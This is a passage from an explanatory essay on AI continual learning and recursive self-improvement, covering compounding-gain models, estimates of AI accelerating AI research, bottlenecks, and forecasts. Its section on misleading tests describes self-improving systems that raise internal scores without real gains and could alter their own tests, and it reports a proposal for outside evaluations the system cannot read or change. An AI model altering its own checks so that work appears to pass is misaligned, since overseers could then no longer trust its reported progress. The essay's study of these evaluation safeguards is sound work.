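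Merging skills that separate copies have learned is harder. Suppose two copies of the two-weight network start with both weights at 0, and one learns task A while the other learns task B. The first ends with weights of 1 and 1, and the second with 3 and 0. Loading either set onto the other copy erases what that copy learned. Averaging them gives 2 and 0.5, which produces 2.5 on task A and 2 on task B, both wrong. Combining the changes may work better in a large network, where they may overlap less, but this isn't guaranteed.

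Suppose 100 copies each learn a different skill in one day. The group then has 100 skills, but no copy has more than one. Training one model on all their data would take 100 days of work, and adding processors would shorten that only until larger batches stopped helping. Keeping 100 adapters or sending each job to the copy that can do it avoids this work. That may be enough for separate jobs such as translation and bookkeeping, but it is less suitable for a job that needs several skills at once, such as designing a drug trial that meets legal and statistical requirements. Notes are the easiest to combine, but two copies may have recorded contradictory conclusions, and someone or something has to work out which is right.

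### Predictions for 2026

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and said it would not be solved within the next few years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed several months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

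By October 2026, published results did not support Douglas's prediction if a solution means a model that keeps adding new skills to its weights while in use. Self-distillation is progress, but learning three skills in a controlled experiment falls far short of that. In March, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI systems still stop learning once deployed and rely on engineers to retrain them, according to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Under a looser definition, an agent that carries useful notes from one job to the next might count, but the two benchmarks show that agents still do this unreliably. Amodei's claim was weaker and is harder to check, since companies may have unpublished results.

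Some commentators doubt that the problem needs a complete solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform society even without continual learning. For learning speed, they are right only if notes and long prompts can replace practice. A gain of 25% suggests that in early 2026 notes and prompts replaced only part of it.

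Developers may also have reasons to keep weights fixed even if forgetting stops being a problem. If a model learned from every conversation, users could teach it to behave badly. Goodhart points out in IBM's article that people trust current systems partly because a model that worked yesterday should work the same way today. A model that changed with each user would need new tests every time it learned something.

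## Do the gains build on one another, and what slows them?

AI models now help to build their successors. In November 2026, outside researchers estimated that one company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. An economic model from September 2026 suggests that this feedback is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people and computers, although it seems to be getting stronger. A company using one model to develop the next differs from a system that rewrites its own learning algorithm, but the feedback can be calculated in a similar way for both.

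### How gains add up

Suppose that a system's first round of self-improvement raises its ability by 10 points, and that each later round gains r times as much as the one before. The total gain then depends heavily on r:

| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | just under 20 | 100 | 260 |

Whether the gains build on one another depends on r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's. If the first gain is 10 and r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. For any r below 1, the total can't exceed the first gain divided by (1 − r). When r is 1, every round adds the same amount. The gains grow from round to round only when r is above 1.

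This model describes the gain per round but leaves out how long each round takes. Suppose r is 0.8, the first round takes ten days, and each later round takes half as long as the last. The system then gains almost 50 points within 20 days and stops improving. If r is 1.2 but each round takes 1.5 times as long as the last, the gain per day falls by a fifth every round. Progress can therefore come in a sudden burst when r is below 1 or slow down when r is above 1.

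Real systems also get outside help. Suppose that people and new computers contribute 10 points in every round, and the system adds half of whatever the previous round gained. The gains are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. The loop doubles the pace of progress, but it can't sustain that pace without the help. If the system added 80% of the previous round's gain instead of half, the pace would approach 50 points a round.

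Most experiments in which AI systems changed themselves suggest an r below 1. SEAL's returns diminished after two rounds, and hyperagents that brought earlier experience to mathematics grading ended up scoring about the same as those that started without it. Nobody has run such a system long enough to measure r well.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the underlying issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to find better algorithms or build faster computers. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its curve for these returns, so that others could check it against the historical record, such as the progress of chess programs. The paper poses this as an open problem and doesn't settle the value of r.

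### How strong is the loop in AI research?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attempts to specify the curve in more detail. It measures algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvement.

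The strength of this feedback is

effect of efficiency on finding more efficiency + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on finding more efficiency)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The term before the plus sign covers how existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. Historical studies put it below 1, because ideas usually become harder to find. The term in brackets is AI's contribution.

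If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage. If it is below 1, growth slows, but the gains don't have to stop at a fixed limit the way they do in the simple model.

To estimate the loop's strength, the paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so when one doubles, the other does too. For the loop to sustain itself, 4.5 extra points would therefore have to roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

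Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score now raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs.

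According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker. But the average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, since later models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did. Two of the paper's economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a research note, they describe the calibration as very loose and say they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration" (METR, 2026).

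The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If he and Cunningham use comparable scales, that puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2 of the required strength. Both estimates fall short of the threshold, but they imply very different rates of progress. In the simple model, a loop of 0.15 raises the pace of progress by less than a fifth, while a loop of 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast.

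### What developers report

Most of the data comes from the AI companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's models could speed up a piece of training code by about 52 times, up from about 3 times. This is a roughly 17-fold improvement on one well-defined task. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results, so Anthropic's research as a whole didn't necessarily speed up by as much.

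Anthropic has also tested its models on choosing research directions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. But research also involves work other than coding. If that work takes up half of researchers' time and doesn't get faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR includes this possible bottleneck in his model of Anthropic's figures.

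In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier ones partly because it includes unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup.

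Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI but considers that share very uncertain. It also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

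If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simple model with outside help, that corresponds to an r of about 0.4. If AI were the only cause, METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 times would correspond to an r between 0.2 and 0.7. These figures assume that the pace has settled, and r could be higher if it is still rising.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Even at face value, the 12-fold estimate would pass Cunningham's 15% threshold only if the internal model's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet were less than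 18 points, and Opus 4.8's lead was already 16.

Data from other companies suggests less progress on everyday work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. OpenAI measures how long a real internal task can be before its models' success rate falls below 80%. According to Naam, this length grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts would predict. His data comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, and METR's comes mainly from Anthropic, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Models may be improving quickly at well-defined tasks and more slowly at messy ones.

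### How much can software do without more computers?

Better algorithms often need more computation before they show their value. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

ability = the smaller of A and T, × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computation available for training. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Doubling T to 20 would then raise ability to 400. Real progress isn't this rigid, but studies have found that recent algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. An AI system that discovered many better algorithms on a fixed set of chips might therefore get less out of them than past trends suggest.

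Research also uses computation. By one estimate in the paper, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. A million AI researchers could propose a million ideas in a day, but they would need chips both to run on and to test those ideas. The share of computing used to run AI agents is growing quickly. A chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

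AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that quickly clears the low branches but leaves people to reach the high ones. In a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, the later improvements took a lot of work. Training became 33 times as fast through 82 separate improvements, an average of about 4% each. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed, and that AI agents had made only small contributions.

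Uneven progress can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that take 50 hours each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a thousand times as fast still leaves just over 50. The loop looks strong at first and then weakens, unless AI learns to improve the other stage too.

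More capable models can loosen some of these limits by earning money that buys more chips and data. This adds another, slower loop, because companies have to build data centres and find the electricity for them. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

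### Tests that mislead

A system can build on an improvement only if it can recognise one. Smaller gains are harder to distinguish from luck, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test tasks. If 200 tasks are enough to detect a gain of 10 points, a gain of 5 needs about 800 and a gain of 2.5 needs about 3,200. With r at 0.5, each round would gain half as much as the last and need about four times as much testing. A system that tested too little would start to keep changes that don't help.

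More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In one round, the agents that revised a training recipe at Amazon raised their internal score sharply, but their leaderboard score barely moved. For systems that can also change their own tests, *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate evaluations. The system may improve the test it uses from day to day, but an outside evaluation, which it can't read, train on or change, checks whether the new test is any better. People have to keep adding tasks to the outside evaluation as the system meets new kinds of work.

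Even a fair test may cover too few skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at writing efficient training code while improving slowly at negotiation or nursing, where checking an answer takes longer. METR's index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so a doubling on it doesn't mean that models acquire every kind of skill twice as fast. Results also depend on which index is used. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks, and Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

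### Trials that have to wait

Some feedback takes a fixed amount of time. If a skill requires 50 trials that must be done one after another, and each takes a day, learning it takes 50 days. Faster processors save little time because the learner spends nearly all of it waiting, and extra copies don't help either. A learner that needs only 10 trials finishes in 10 days. When feedback is slow, a better learning algorithm therefore speeds up learning far more than a faster computer does.

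Slow feedback also delays self-improvement itself. In the simple model with r at 1.2, a system that completes ten rounds a year gains 260 points in its first year. If the system must wait four months for real-world results in each round, it completes three rounds and gains 36 points. The gains still accelerate, but over years instead of months.

Robots face this problem more than most AI systems. A robot that practises folding laundry has to pick up real cloth, and someone or something has to unfold it before the next attempt. Zhou and colleagues list further difficulties: a robot's sensors record only part of what happened, the same action can have different results, parts break, and a mistake can injure someone. To find out whether a change helped, the robot has to repeat the task many times.

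In their survey, Zhou and colleagues define recursive self-improvement for robots strictly. A robot must use physical experience to change how it improves, and the changed procedure must then produce a better robot than the old procedure does from the same starting point, with the same experience and budget. This comparison distinguishes a better way of improving from a robot that is simply better already. The gain must also extend across tasks. They found no system in the literature that meets this definition.

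Simulation can remove much of the waiting. Suppose a simulator can replace 40 of the 50 trials and run them in an hour. The robot then needs ten days of physical practice, and running the simulator a hundred times as fast would save less than an hour. The remaining trials cover whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, and Zhou and colleagues note that physics simulators reproduce contact between objects only approximately. A simulator therefore helps more with walking on a flat floor than with handling wet cloth.

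A robot can also use its physical trials to correct the simulator. If the corrected simulator helps with many later tasks, a few days of real practice could save weeks. Like other kinds of transfer, this works only when the new tasks involve similar objects and movements.

### Can software outrun the world?

The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects that an AI system can't overcome the limits of its hardware by rewriting itself, and that new abilities need testing in the real world.

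The part about hardware is true of any one algorithm, but algorithms have improved. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The same chips can therefore do far more. But researchers found those methods while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and a system with a fixed supply might not find as many.

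In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, step-by-step contact with the real world. If so, an AI system that automated research inside a data centre would become excellent at research but not at everything else. It would have to work in hospitals, factories and offices before it mastered what people do there.

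The best reply to both is that every learner needs contact with the world, but how much it needs depends on the learner. In the example with 50 trials, a better learning algorithm needed fewer results, though it still had to wait for each one. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow progress will probably come before broad progress, but they allow that a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights while in use, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

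We can't tell from faster coding whether such an algorithm exists, because that is a question about sample efficiency. Bentley's and Reed's objections are also weaker for mathematics and much of programming, where the problems and tests come from within the field.

### What do the forecasts assume?

Forecasts that depend on these loops differ partly because they predict different events. OpenAI has set itself a target. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and timelines, revised its forecasts after METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

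| Source | Event | Date | Assumption about learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Says nothing about learning skills outside research |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 | Models soon acquire good judgement about research |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Other skills follow within months |
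| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | No shared assumption |

The institute's dates are medians, and they apply only if such a system arrives before 2100. Its standard requires the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in each occupation, and a system could meet OpenAI's target while still being far from that.

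The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a great deal. In December 2025, its model put largely autonomous software development in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to Isshiki's Japanese commentary *AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, then moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the METR report was the biggest single reason for the group's revision. All of the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%.

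The group thinks people are still needed mainly for research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas. McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which is consistent with this view.

A forecast that AI will soon take over research assumes only that narrow progress will continue. A forecast that it will take over all white-collar work also assumes that models will learn many other jobs quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes forecasts of this kind, in which automated researchers first develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. Models then learn new fields mostly from synthetic data (data generated by AI systems), and need only a small amount of real-world experience to check the result. METR's report provides the least evidence about this step, because an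 index of well-defined tasks can rise twice as fast even if models need as many examples as before to learn an unfamiliar job.
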